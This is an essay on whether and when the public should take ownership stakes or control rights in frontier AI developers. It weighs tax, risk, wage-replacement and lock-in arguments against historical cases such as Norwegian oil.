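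Companies also pay taxes, and a tax on profits works much like a non-voting stake. The federal government taxes corporate profits at 21%, so it would collect $2.1 billion from a developer with a taxable profit of $10 billion. A 21% non-voting stake would bring in the same amount if the company paid out all its pre-tax profits. The two differ while a developer is losing money, as OpenAI did in 2025, because its shareholders can become very rich from a rising share price before the company owes much tax. That is an argument for changing when and how the government taxes such gains, but it doesn't yet explain why the government should own the shares.

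Drug companies are a close comparison. Many medicines began in laboratories that the National Institutes of Health funded. Under the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980, universities can patent discoveries they make with federal money and license them to companies. The government keeps a free licence for its own use and a limited power to require further licences, but it gets no shares in the drugmaker. Some critics consider this a bad bargain, because the public pays for the research and then again for the medicine. If they are right, the government should ask for better terms when it hands over the money, since failing to do so hardly entitles it to half of a drugmaker decades later.

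The public has a much stronger claim in return for future support than for past support. According to the Miami Herald's *Three ways Trump could get a stake in AI firms*, the United States got a 10% stake in Intel in exchange for billions of dollars in funding. The government could ask for something similar from a developer that wanted public money or loan guarantees, and the developer could refuse. The government could also ask for something other than shares. Brookings, an American think tank, emphasises fair access for competitors to essential infrastructure, while Konwinski wants a well-funded research commons that lets scientists work at the frontier without joining a private company.

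Blasi's remedy is milder than his argument. He would let public funds borrow money to buy shares in AI companies, and he says he isn't talking about nationalisation. A fund that pays the market price needs no moral claim on the company, since anyone can buy shares that way. He needs his argument only to justify his other suggestions, such as a special tax on the industry's use of electricity and the internet, or asking developers to give the funds options on 1% of their equity each year.

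Investors also object to any free transfer because they risked their money and most of the public did not. Suppose an investor puts $1 billion into each of two developers. One becomes worthless and the other triples in value, so the investor's $2 billion becomes $3 billion. If the state takes half of the successful holding, the investor is left with $1.5 billion, an overall loss of $500 million. The state would also take half of the failed company, but that would not reduce the investor's loss because the company is worthless. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, presents it as an advantage that the companies, not the government, would bear the losses if their value fell, but this is what investors object to.

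The objection has limits, because taxpayers also paid for research that led nowhere, and Anthropic's earliest outside investors got their shares so cheaply that they might well have accepted a smaller gain. This suggests those investors could have given up something, but it doesn't show that half is fair. The public-inputs argument supports cash-flow rights where the government bargains for them in return for new support. It supports public control only to the extent that the bargain provides for it.

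### The public bears the risks

Frontier AI could seriously harm people who don't use it or own any of it, for example through a cyberattack on a hospital. People should have a say in decisions that expose them to serious danger. Philosophers call a general version of this idea the all-affected principle. On this view, the public should have part of the control that founders, trustees and directors now hold.

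The comparison with search supports the public's claim better here. A badly run search engine can do a lot of damage, but it's hard to see how it would kill thousands of people in one accident, and one AI developer's own leaders say that more advanced AI might. Drug companies are a harder comparison for the public's claim, because their mistakes can also kill, yet patients don't get votes at their annual meetings. Instead, a regulator tests a company's evidence and can take a medicine off the market, and patients can sue.

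The main objection to basing ownership on risk is that people in danger are entitled to safety rules, and a share of the profits would not make them any safer. It might even make them less safe. *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (Schneier on Security, 2026) argues that public ownership would tie the public interest to corporate profits. In its example, if Nvidia's value doubled from $5 trillion to $10 trillion, the fund's Nvidia stake would double too, and its managers would want chip sales as much as any private investor. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute made a similar point to Reuters about the Intel deal, warning that the government may come to care more about its investment than about protecting the public. Even governments that own no shares want their AI industries to grow, for tax revenue and military strength, so a stake would strengthen an existing incentive.

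The objection is less convincing against giving the public control rights but no share of the profits. A developer's staff may learn of a new danger months before anyone outside the company. A public director or the holder of a golden share could hear about it early and stop a release. This is a reasonable case for a veto over a short list of dangerous decisions, but not for half the votes on everything, because the people at risk have no special claim to set the company's prices or choose its offices.

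The public may also have a claim to some money. Shareholders have limited liability, so they can lose only what they invested. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion causes $3 trillion of damage. Even if the victims take the whole company, they or the taxpayers must absorb the remaining $2 trillion. In effect, the public insures the developer for free. If such a disaster had a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening each year, a fair premium for the uncovered part would be $2 billion a year. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real probability.

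Such a premium should rise and fall with the danger the developer poses, whereas dividends from a shareholding rise with profits however dangerous the developer is. So the risk-bearing argument supports some control rights and perhaps an insurance charge, but no general right to the profits. The argument also applies to people in other countries, who would get no votes from an American fund.

### AI may replace wages

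People might need a share of AI's profits even if they contributed nothing to it and it never harmed them in any other way. The economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made the best-known recent version of this argument in late 2025. In outline:

1. AI and robots will eventually be able to do nearly all paid work.
2. Nearly all income will then go to the owners of capital, such as computers, robots and the companies that own them.
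3. Most people own little capital.
4. Without redistribution, they will fall ever further behind and may lose their political power as well.

Trammell and Patel accept in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that extra capital has usually helped workers. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands, so as hammers become plentiful, each earns its owner less and hands become more valuable. This would stop if robots could swing the hammers.

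Economists measure the difference by the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, usually written σ. If σ is 2, a 10% rise in wages relative to the cost of equipment leads firms to use about 20% more equipment per worker. When capital per worker grows by a factor g, the ratio of capital income to labour income changes by a factor of g^(1 − 1/σ). The ratio therefore falls if σ is below 1 and rises if σ is above 1. The table shows an example where capital starts with 35% of all income.

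| Elasticity of substitution | Capital's share after capital per worker grows fourfold | After it grows a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12% | 0.5% |
| 2 | 52% | 84% |

Most estimates of σ for the present economy are well below 1. Trammell and Patel expect AI to push it above 1, and emphasise how few people would benefit. On the Gini scale, where 0 means that everyone has the same amount and 1 means that one person has everything, American income before redistribution is at 0.42, wealth at 0.75 and ownership of listed shares above 0.9. In 2022 about 42% of Americans held no shares at all. Poorer households that do have wealth often have it in their homes, which do not become more productive when robots improve.

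The economist Brian Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, thinks labour's share of income is unlikely to fall to zero. That would require either that people be no better than machines at anything, even relatively, or that capital keep accumulating forever. Investors will keep adding capital only while the return covers its loss of value and compensates them for waiting. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value each year because better hardware replaces it, and savers want 3% for waiting, the next machine must earn 33% a year however many machines already exist. Albrecht considers it more natural for capital's share to settle below 100%, perhaps at 60% or 70%.

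Income would still shift a great deal in that case, although a smaller share for labour needn't mean lower wages. If labour's share fell from 65% to 30% while the economy tripled in size, total wages would rise by 38%. But wages can also fall. Paul Krugman recalls that David Ricardo, writing during the Industrial Revolution, came to believe that machines could reduce wages even as total output grew.

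Economists disagree about how AI will affect jobs. In a 2026 Wall Street Journal survey of 16 leading economists, eight expected AI to cause no net change in jobs, five expected losses and three expected gains (beSpacific, *We Must Act Now*, 2026). A month later, about 200 economists and AI leaders signed a statement that AI could bring "large-scale job displacement" as well as major gains in living standards (Fortune, 2026). Jacobin's *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (2026) argues that technology executives who predict mass job losses can hardly call partial nationalisation unfair. This is a fair reply to those executives, but it doesn't apply to shareholders who made no such prediction, and it isn't evidence that the prediction is true.

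Trammell and Patel want high, progressive taxes on capital, ideally with international coordination. Albrecht replies that such taxes would hurt workers for as long as production still depends on them. Savers would invest less because they would keep less of the return, firms would have fewer machines for each worker, and wages would fall. A surprise levy on existing shares would avoid some of this, since nobody can undo past investment. But according to its summary, Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would also apply the levy to new AI companies once they were large enough, so investors would expect it and demand higher returns before investing.

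It is also unclear that AI developers are the right companies to own. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) surveys the proposed policies and concludes that spreading the ownership of capital, or the income from it, would reduce inequality most reliably under full automation. But in the paper's model, software is easy to copy, so the scarce and valuable things are computers and robots. Anthropic rents much of its computing power, so a fund with shares only in Anthropic might miss most of the money. Sanders's bill partly avoids this problem by including companies that run AI data centres or make advanced robots. A fund that owned shares across the whole stock market would avoid it more completely, and its managers would not have to predict which companies will win.

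A narrower proposal would give shares to the workers of the firms that automate. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models firms that save on wages by automating but also lose sales, because workers without wages spend less. Each firm keeps all of its own savings but bears only part of the lost spending it causes, so together they automate too much. If workers own part of the firms, they spend some of the profits they receive, and each firm has more reason to hold back. In the model, this reduces the excess automation but can't eliminate it.

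In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that inequality would matter much in such a rich world. He argues that a very small tax could keep everyone in great comfort, and that people with plenty to live on have little reason to mind if others own galaxies. He takes the loss of power more seriously. Workers can now strike, and governments need their taxes and military service. People who depend entirely on redistribution have no such leverage, so what they receive is in effect charity. Trammell and Patel reply that power can also come from the ability to cause destruction, which may remain widespread, and that societies could deliberately preserve democracy, as office workers preserve their fitness by going to the gym. Their reply seems optimistic, since an army of robots might make popular resistance hopeless.

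The lost-income argument is the strongest of the four for public cash-flow rights, but only if AI replaces a large part of human labour. Even then, a tax might work as well as shares. The argument supports control rights less directly, because votes held by a government add to that government's power, and citizens gain from them only while they can still remove it. RadicalxChange thinks a stake would at least be harder to take away than a benefit payment. Alaska's experience is discouraging. Its fund still pays residents a yearly dividend, but Blasi complains that the legislature and governor have raided the money to close a state budget gap.

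## Why settle ownership early rather than wait?

Someone can accept that the public has a claim on AI developers and still prefer to wait. If AI replaces most wages in 2040, a legislature could tax or buy the developers then, when everybody would know which companies had succeeded and how many people had lost their jobs. The argument for deciding sooner has four premises:

1. Who owns the developers affects what they do and who gains from them.
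2. Ownership becomes harder to change as the money and power at stake grow.
3. People already know enough to choose a tolerable arrangement.
4. A public decision would turn out better than whatever the firms would otherwise choose for themselves.

These premises support deciding soon, but not any particular decision. A legislature that accepted all four could still choose to keep the developers private. The case for deciding soon also depends on how much ownership affects outcomes. One share carries half the votes at Anthropic, so it clearly matters who holds it. But if taxes and safety laws could achieve the same results under any owner, there would be little reason to hurry.

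### Why change may get harder

One reason to settle ownership early is the fear of lock-in, meaning that ownership will become harder to change. Gregory Unruh applied the idea to energy in 1999. Power stations, the companies that run them and the laws that govern them developed together, and each made the others harder to replace. In AI, lock-in could come from the owners of the developers, from savers and from governments.

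As their shares rise in value, owners have more money to spend on lobbying and more reason to spend it. Suppose a bill would transfer 5% of Anthropic to the public without payment. At the company's September 2025 valuation of $183 billion, the owners would have lost about $9 billion, so lowering the bill's chances by one percentage point would have been worth about $92 million to them. At the November 2026 valuation of $1.5 trillion, it would have been worth $750 million. Campaigners think the whole industry spent about $79 million on the 2026 elections. That is far less, which suggests that companies doubt political spending is that effective or don't yet feel threatened.

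More people now have a fortune to defend, too. Mint's *Anthropic IPO raises $81 billion at $1.75 trillion valuation* cites an estimate that about 2,800 Anthropic employees could each hold at least $1 million in shares they have already earned. The founders have pledged to give away most of their shares, but the charities that expect the money will also want the price to stay high.

Savers come to depend on the shares mostly through index funds, and more will if Anthropic and SpaceX join the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies. Neither had joined when Anthropic listed, according to Marketplace's *Anthropic unseats SpaceX as biggest IPO ever* (2026). A saver with $200,000 in a retirement account, 4% of it in frontier developers, would lose $4,000 if the state took half of the developers' shares, but only $400 if it took 5%. Many voters would resent the first loss and hardly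 notice the second, so savers are a bigger obstacle to Bernie Sanders's plan than to a small stake. The many Americans who own no shares would lose nothing directly.

A government might come to depend on an AI developer the way it depends on an electricity supplier. If a model handled benefit claims or military planning, officials would hesitate to provoke a company that could withdraw it or stop improving it. But this dependence would also give the government a motive to take control of the company, and a government can compel a domestic company in ways that an ordinary customer can't. It's hard to say in advance which effect would be larger.

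Events in 2026 complicate the claim that changing ownership only gets harder with time. The Irish Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the US government a 5% stake, when the company was worth $852 billion and the public was becoming more worried about data centres, jobs and cyber security. Sanders's bill came in the same year. Both followed the enormous rise in the developers' value. Perhaps AI's growing importance first makes voters pay attention, and only later makes the owners too powerful to displace. The best time to act would then fall between those two points, and nobody could be sure of recognising it.

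### Collingridge's dilemma

In his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*, the technology policy researcher David Collingridge argued that a technology is easy to change early on, but nobody can yet foresee its effects well enough to know what to change. By the time the effects are obvious, industries and habits depend on the technology, so changing it is slow and expensive.

OpenAI's history shows how little even well-informed people may know at the start. Its founders set it up as a nonprofit in 2015, but within four years they needed outside investors. If Congress had required every AI laboratory to be a nonprofit in 2015, it would have been following the best advice of the time, but it would probably have had to repeal the law or watch the work move elsewhere.

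Legislators can now see who the main developers are, what their charters permit and roughly how much training costs. They still don't know how much labour AI will replace, whether profits will go to developers or to chip and data-centre companies, or which developers will survive. So it is plausible that people know enough to make a tolerable choice if the arrangement is modest and works under many outcomes, but much less plausible if it depends on a particular forecast.

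Collingridge wanted societies to proceed in small steps, keep technologies flexible and learn quickly while mistakes did little harm, rather than decide everything early or wait. For ownership, this favours arrangements that a later legislature can revise. A fund can sell non-voting shares, but a government that has merged three developers into a state agency can't easily restore the competition it removed.

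### Agreement before anyone knows who will win

People often find it easier to agree on rules before they know how the rules will affect them. Card players can easily agree on the value of each card before the deal, but not after they have looked at their hands. Buchanan and Tullock (1962) apply this to politics in *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of their book *The Calculus of Consent*. A person who can't predict which side she will be on in future disputes has no reason to favour rules that help one side, so she looks for rules that work well for people in general.

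The philosopher John Rawls used a similar idea to define justice. He asked what principles people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing whether they would be rich or poor, talented or not. According to Econlib, an online library of economics, Buchanan later called Rawls's setting "closely related to" his and Tullock's. The main difference is that Rawls imagined ignorance that nobody really has, while Buchanan and Tullock relied on ordinary uncertainty about the future. That uncertainty can disappear over time, so it matters when people decide.

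OpenAI, Anthropic and Google still don't know which of them will be worth most in ten years, so each could accept a rule that takes the same percentage from all of them. OpenAI suggested a rule like this, under which every leading American developer would hand over a similar stake. This uncertainty helps the developers agree on how to divide a burden, but it does much less to make them accept the burden, because they know that a developer will have to pay. If one of three equally matched companies will win and pay, each has a one-in-three chance of paying, while the general public has none.

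Buchanan and Tullock warn that their analysis has little relevance where one group already has a clear and lasting advantage, because a dominant group acting from economic motives would not agree to rules that gave everyone else an equal position. Anthropic's founders, with around $20 billion of shares each, already know they will do well out of AI. Workers are less certain. A lawyer can't tell whether AI will make her redundant or double her income, so lawyers, drivers and programmers could probably still agree on insurance for whoever turns out to lose.

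The same theory sets a high standard for changing property rights. Buchanan and Tullock weigh two drawbacks of any collective decision. One is the harm a person expects from decisions made against her interests, which falls as more people have to agree. The other is the time and bargaining needed to reach agreement, which rises steeply as the rule approaches unanimity. When a decision could take away someone's property, the possible harm is so large that she would want a rule close to unanimity. Without one, she might rationally put up with the harm private owners do. On this view, a bill that took half of a company's shares after a 51% vote would be no improvement on leaving the company alone.

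This is a serious objection to the premise that a public decision would be better than the firms' default, but it assumes that existing property rights are the natural starting point. Requiring near-unanimity gives present owners a veto, however they acquired what they own. Most people accept ordinary taxes, which also take property after majority votes. A more modest lesson is that a transfer with broad support would be fairer and more likely to survive the next election than one that passed by a few votes.

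### A promise made while it is cheap

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposes that AI companies promise early, before they have a serious prospect of extraordinary profits, to give away part of any they make. A company that signs transfers no shares and keeps all its control rights. It gives up only a claim on income it may never earn. *Democratising AI* (2023), which surveys ways to share the profits of AI, treats the clause as a middle option when taxation may be inadequate.

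The amount owed depends on the company's profits as a share of gross world product, the total output of the world economy. As with income tax, each successive slice of profits is charged at a higher rate.

| Profits as a share of world output | Portion of that slice the company gives away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Over 10% | 50% |

The paper's example is a company that makes $5 trillion in profit in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion, both in 2010 dollars. The company owes nothing on the first $268 billion. It owes 1% on profits between $268 billion and $2.68 trillion, or about $24 billion, and 20% on the remaining $2.32 trillion, or $464 billion. The total is $488 billion, just under a tenth of its profits.

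In 2019 the expected cost of this promise would have been very low. O'Keefe and colleagues put it at $649 million, assuming that the company has a 1% chance of reaching such profits and discounting future payments at 10% a year. That is about 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015. The cost would rise quickly as success came closer. If the company had a 20% chance of reaching the same profits in ten years, the promise would cost around $400 billion today, and its shareholders would surely object.

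Promising early also has a legal advantage. American directors must act in the company's interests, but courts usually defer to their judgment about donations and assess a decision by what the directors could know at the time. O'Keefe and colleagues compare the clause with stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, which later earned him over $5.3 billion before tax. That sum would have been absurd pay from a company then worth about $100 million, but granting the options was a reasonable gamble. Directors who promised half a trillion dollars a year shortly before the money arrived would find their decision harder to defend.

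The paper considers two objections. The first is that governments should tax the profits instead. The paper accepts that this might be better, but points out that a company can sign a contract without waiting for a political majority, and that the money from it could go to people in other countries. The second is that companies will evade the clause through accounting or by breaking the contract, and the paper's only answer is careful drafting and enforcement.

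OpenAI's history suggests that evasion is the more serious problem. Its cap on investors' returns worked much like a windfall clause, but the company removed the cap in 2025 and gave the nonprofit a shareholding in exchange. OpenAI had given up little when it made the promise, and nobody had made the cap hard enough to remove. An early promise therefore needs an independent party who can enforce it and has no reason to renegotiate.

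### What an early stake would have cost

Buying shares is another way to act early, and the rise in Anthropic's valuation alone seems to justify it. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype* puts the company's value at about $20 billion in 2024. Business Standard's *Anthropic taps IPO lawyers as it races towards listing ahead of OpenAI* (2025) gives $183 billion for September 2025 and around $350 billion soon afterwards. Fortune (2026) reported $380 billion in February 2026, and Gerut (2026) gives $965 billion for the last private round before the listing.

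| Date | Value of Anthropic | Price of a 5% stake |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | About $20 billion | $1 billion |
| September 2025 | $183 billion | $9.2 billion |
| November 2025 | About $350 billion | $17.5 billion |
| February 2026 | $380 billion | $19 billion |
| May 2026 | $965 billion | $48 billion |
| November 2026, at the offer price | About $1.5 trillion | $75 billion |

On these figures, a government that bought 5% in September 2025 would have paid $66 billion less than one that waited until the listing. The real difference is smaller, because Anthropic kept issuing new shares. It raised $30 billion in February and $65 billion in May, then roughly $105 billion from new shares in November. If each valuation includes the money raised, a government that bought 5% and never bought more would have ended up with about 4%, worth roughly $60 billion, which is still more than six times the original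 price.

Some public investors did make gains like this. The Singaporean state fund GIC had invested at least $4.5 billion in Anthropic since September 2025, and that investment was worth about $15 billion at the offer price, according to UA.News' *Сінгапурський фонд GIC має намір зберегти інвестиції в ШІ-компанію Anthropic*. The University of Michigan turned an early $20 million investment in OpenAI into $2 billion, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*.

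Buying early at a fair price saves nothing on average, because the price already includes the chance of success. Suppose a company has a 10% chance of becoming worth 1,000 and will otherwise fail. Leaving interest aside, a fair price today is 100. If the company succeeds, early buyers will seem to have bought it for a tenth of its value. But a fund that bought ten such companies would have paid 1,000 in total and, on average, would own one success worth 1,000 and nine failures.

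The same reasoning applies to Anthropic. A price of $183 billion would have been fair if the company had a 12% chance of reaching $1.5 trillion and an 88% chance of becoming worthless. There were many possible outcomes in between, but the calculation shows why the later price can't prove that the earlier one was a bargain. Tables like the one above include Anthropic because it succeeded and leave out the AI companies that failed. A government in 2021 would have had to choose among all of them.

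Prices can also fall while a buyer waits. In August 2026 some of Anthropic's backers expected a valuation of at least $2 trillion, according to Gerut. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) reported that by November some prospective buyers were considering a valuation of $1.1 trillion. A 5% stake would cost $100 billion at the higher valuation and $55 billion at the lower, so a government that rushed to buy at the August estimate could have overpaid by $45 billion.

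Two replies support part of the price argument. The first is that investors usually demand some reward for risk, so risky shares may earn more on average than safe bonds. A public fund could collect that reward, but taxpayers would bear the risk. The second is that markets have underestimated AI and still do. Someone who expects AI to replace nearly all labour might reasonably believe this. A government that acted on this belief would be betting public money against professional investors, many of whom have heard the same forecasts.

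The share price doesn't matter if the state takes shares without paying. A levy of 5% of the shares yields 5% of the company whether it happens in 2025 or 2035, and by 2035 the state would know which companies were worth owning. Rising prices are therefore no reason to impose a levy early, so its supporters need to show that it would be harder to pass later.

### Insurance and political feasibility

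Buying early can make sense as insurance, even if it earns nothing on average. Suppose a household earns $60,000 a year in wages and faces a 10% chance that AI will cut them to $20,000. For $3,000, it can buy AI shares that will pay $30,000 if the cut happens and nothing otherwise.

| | AI does not replace the wages (90%) | AI replaces the wages (10%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without shares | $60,000 | $20,000 | $56,000 |
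| With shares | $57,000 | $47,000 | $56,000 |

The average is the same in both rows, but the household with shares avoids the worst outcome. People buy fire insurance for the same reason, although most of them never make a claim. The household also has to get the shares early, because once it is clear that AI is replacing wages, they will already cost $30,000, and a household with an income of $20,000 can't buy them. O'Keefe and colleagues similarly describe the Windfall Clause as a kind of "unemployability insurance".

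This insurance works only if the shares rise when wages fall. According to Hindustan Times, some investors worry about competition from cheaper open-source AI. If free models did most people's jobs, wages could collapse while the developers earned very little, and the household would have paid $3,000 for nothing. A fund that also held chipmakers, data centres and ordinary companies that benefit from AI would protect the household better. A national government can instead tax the gains when they arrive, without buying shares in advance. Buying early is therefore less necessary for the United States than for a country with no large developer to tax, unless the power to tax AI companies is likely to weaken.

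The other reason to act early despite the objection about fair prices is political. A transfer can meet much less resistance at an earlier date, even if its expected cost is the same. People usually object less to giving up a small chance of a fortune than to handing over part of a fortune they already have. Early on, they also haven't borrowed against the fortune, promised it to charity or planned their retirement around it.

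OpenAI's suggestion shows that a small transfer of ownership is at least open to discussion. According to The Irish Times, its executives proposed that each leading developer put 5% of its equity into a fund like Alaska's. OpenAI's share would have been worth about $43 billion at its valuation then. But talks were at an early, "conceptual" stage, it was unclear whether the other companies would take part, and the plan might need an act of Congress. In May 2026 the OpenAI Foundation had called for giving people "a stake and a voice" in economic change, not only support after others had made the decisions. Putting 5% of equity into a fund would give the public a financial stake but very little say in those decisions.

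The Irish Times described the offer less generously, as an attempt to clear political obstacles. Acting early could lock in a low public stake, though waiting could lock in none at all. If Congress accepted 5% in 2027, developers could call the matter closed when a later Congress asked for more, and officials who managed the new fund would have their own reasons to protect its value.

### The value of keeping options open

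The economics of investment offers a precise argument for waiting. An irreversible decision has a hidden cost because it ends the opportunity to learn more first. *The new option view of investment* (Dixit and Pindyck, 1995) gives a simple introduction to the idea, and *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) works through an example about a factory.

The factory costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever, at no running cost. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will change permanently to $150 or $50, with equal probability, and the interest rate is 10%. If the firm builds now, its expected income is worth $1,100 today, for an expected gain of $300.

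If the firm waits a year, it can build only if the price rises. The factory would then be worth $1,650, for a gain of $850. That gain has a 50% chance and comes a year later, so the option to wait is worth 0.5 × $850 ÷ 1.1, or $386, today. If the price falls, the firm doesn't build and loses nothing. Building at once is profitable, but waiting is worth $86 more.

Pindyck shows that the firm should build immediately if the factory cost less than $642, because the income it would lose by waiting would outweigh the benefit of learning the price. The firm should also build now if it could not build later.

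People who want to settle ownership early fear that waiting could mean never settling it. Suppose the firm in the factory example might lose the opportunity to build during the year it waits. Waiting is then worth $386 multiplied by the probability that the opportunity survives. If the chance of losing it is above about 22%, waiting is worth less than the $300 from building now, so the firm should build. Nobody knows the equivalent probability for AI ownership, but it is what the two sides really disagree about. Someone who thinks lock-in is 5% likely in the next few years should usually wait for better information, while someone who thinks it is 50% likely should usually act.

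The answer also depends on how easily the public decision can be reversed. A fund can sell listed shares, although a very large sale would lower the price. Nationalisation is much harder to undo, because investors leave, staff find other jobs and agencies reorganise around their new powers. Keeping options open is therefore a strong reason to avoid early nationalisation but a weak reason to avoid a small public stake.

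A legislature could pass a rule now whose effects depend on later facts, such as a levy that begins only if a developer's profits exceed a set share of national income. The Windfall Clause works this way. Such a rule lets the legislature act while it has the political opportunity and leaves the size of the payment open until more is known. But a later legislature can repeal it before any payment is due.

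### The wrong owner

An early public decision could also put control in the wrong hands. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) lists among AI's risks its concentration in fewer hands and the possibility that it freezes today's moral and political views before people have had time to develop better ones. A government with voting control over every major developer would concentrate power more than the present arrangement does. The government of 2033 would inherit the same shares, and voters who trust the government of 2027 might not trust it.

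Without a public decision, the firms' own arrangements remain in place. Anthropic's founders and trustees and OpenAI's foundation don't answer to voters, and OpenAI has already rewritten its structure once. But a Congress that depends on campaign money might write a worse arrangement than either company has, and might favour the companies with the best lobbyists. A public decision is therefore easier to defend as an improvement if it is narrow, such as taking a non-voting stake, than if it transfers control.

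### Fear of seizure

Investors may put less money into AI if they expect the state to take part of their gains. Suppose a project costs $100 million and has a 50% chance of returning $240 million, so its expected return is $120 million. If investors think there is a 50% chance that the state will take half of any return, their expected return falls to $90 million and they won't invest. If they expect a levy of exactly 5%, their expected return is $114 million, so they go ahead.

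Uncertainty about the levy can do as much harm as the levy itself. Pindyck argues that for irreversible investments, stable and credible policy may matter more than tax incentives. This partly supports settling the question early. If Congress settled on 5% and investors believed it would stop there, they might invest more than they would during years of argument over a levy of anywhere from zero to 50%. But one Congress can't bind the next, and a first levy may make a second seem more likely.

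International investment treaties try to solve a similar problem. Nearly 2,700 agreements protect foreign investors from host governments. Investors invest too little if they fear that new rules will destroy the value of their assets, and governments may regulate too much if they never have to compensate investors. *Economics of International Investment Agreements* (Horn and Tangerås, 2021), which is also the source of the treaty count, finds conditions under which compensation rules with suitable exceptions solve both problems. A fund that bought its shares would worry investors less than one that took them without paying, but it would need money to buy them.

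So far the fear has not stopped investors. UA.News reported that five months after Sanders proposed to take half of the largest AI companies, Anthropic priced its shares at $83, above its earlier range of $70 to $78, and enlarged the sale. Investors may have accepted the risk, but it seems much more likely that they thought the bill had almost no chance of passing. The sale is therefore weak evidence of how they would react to a bill that might pass.

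### Do governments gain leverage by waiting?

In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), the economist Raymond Vernon described how the governments of poorer countries gain bargaining power over multinational companies once those companies have invested. Before a company builds a mine, it can go elsewhere, so the government offers generous terms. Once the mine exists, the company can't move it, and the government can demand higher taxes or seize it. Vernon called this the obsolescing bargain. If it applied to AI, a government should let investors build first and ask for a share later.

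Developers have made large commitments, but most of Anthropic's roughly $900 billion is money it has promised to pay in future, often for machines that other companies own. A data centre can't leave the country and its chips soon lose value, while a model's weights fit in a file and the engineers can take jobs elsewhere. The obsolescing bargain therefore probably gives a government more leverage over the owners of data centres than over a developer that rents them.

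*From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) reviews decades of research and finds that Vernon's theory explained the seizure of mines and oilfields in the 1970s fairly well but had much weaker support in manufacturing. One study found that bargains did not generally turn against manufacturers, particularly in high technology. A company that keeps supplying new technology gives the government a continuing reason to treat it well, and a frontier developer releases a better model every few months.

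Mexico's car industry is an especially difficult case for people who want to wait. The government's bargaining power was greatest when foreign carmakers first wanted access to the Mexican market, according to research that Eden and colleagues cite. The companies gained power after they built ties with local suppliers and dealers. Supporters of early action predict something similar for AI. Even in mining, allies helped companies. When Chile nationalised its copper mines in 1971, the American company Kennecott, which had cultivated partners in Chile and abroad, got nearly full compensation, while Anaconda, which had no Chilean allies, got none.

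Eden and colleagues conclude that governments and companies bargain repeatedly over many policies, and that neither side always gains with time. The same may be true of AI ownership. A state that declined to take shares in 2027 could still bargain over taxes, export permits and government contracts in 2030, and could ask for shares in return for concessions on any of them.

### What evidence would decide between them

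Several of these disagreements are about facts that researchers could check. If lock-in is growing, the same proposal should lose support in Congress as the developers become more valuable, and legislators whose constituents own many AI shares should oppose it more. If support keeps rising along with share prices, as it seemed to in 2026, waiting is less dangerous than supporters of early action believe. Comparing countries would also help, because some governments will rely on a single developer while others divide their purchases.

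The insurance argument depends on whether AI shares rise when wages fall. Economists could compare the share prices of developers, chipmakers and data-centre companies with wages in the jobs most exposed to AI. If wages in those jobs fell while developers' profits stayed low, the public would have taken a risk by buying a stake in developers early and received little protection in return.

Waiting for more information is useful only if it arrives in time to affect the decision. Investors' estimates of Anthropic's value fell by almost half in little more than a month before the listing, so a great deal is still uncertain. We may learn within a few years which developers can cover their computing costs. But the effect on wages could take decades to become clear, and any lock-in may already have happened by then. Estimates of how soon these uncertainties will be resolved, and how soon lock-in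 could happen, would be more useful than another valuation.

We will learn who has more bargaining power when a government makes a burdensome demand of a developer. If the company moves its training abroad or wins an exemption, the research on high technology will look like the better guide. If it complies because its suppliers' data centres can't move, Vernon's work on mines will look more relevant. Whether early promises last also needs watching. OpenAI's cap on returns lasted about six years, and Anthropic's trust has yet to face a public conflict with the founders in which they would save billions if the trust gave way.

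## How did early decisions on ownership turn out in other industries?

Governments have previously had to decide who would own a new industry, and the results give some evidence about whether deciding early helps. Norwegian oil, Alaskan oil, American nuclear material and communications satellites are useful cases. In each, officials knew they were dealing with something important, but most of the money had yet to come in.

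### Norwegian oil

In 1958 Norway's Geological Survey told the foreign ministry it could rule out finding oil off the coast. Four years later the American company Phillips Petroleum offered $160,000 a month for a licence to explore Norway's whole share of the North Sea, according to Norwegian Petroleum's *Norway's petroleum history*, an official account. The government refused to give one company the whole area. In 1963 it declared that any resources under the seabed belonged to the state, and from 1965 it licensed separate blocks to companies.

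At first the oil companies had the stronger bargaining position. Early wells were disappointing, and in the spring of 1969 several companies began closing their Norwegian offices, according to the Norwegian Petroleum Museum. The government needed their money and expertise to keep drilling. Meland's *Control of Statfjord and the key blocks* explains that Norway therefore shaped its policy largely around the companies' demands. Officials asked for state shares in negotiations, but the government did not require them.

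Just before Christmas 1969, Phillips reported that it had found Ekofisk, one of the largest offshore oilfields ever discovered. Norwegian politicians therefore knew there was a lot of oil when they made the country's main ownership decisions a few years later, but they did not know how much, or that its price would roughly quadruple in 1973 and 1974.

In February 1972 Shell and Esso told Norway's industry ministry about a huge oil find they had kept secret. It was on the British side of the boundary, but they thought the oil extended into two Norwegian blocks and asked for a licence to both. In return they offered the state a 12.5% royalty and a 30% carried interest, which is an option to join a project after it succeeds. The state pays for exploration only if the companies find a commercial field, and not until that field is producing.

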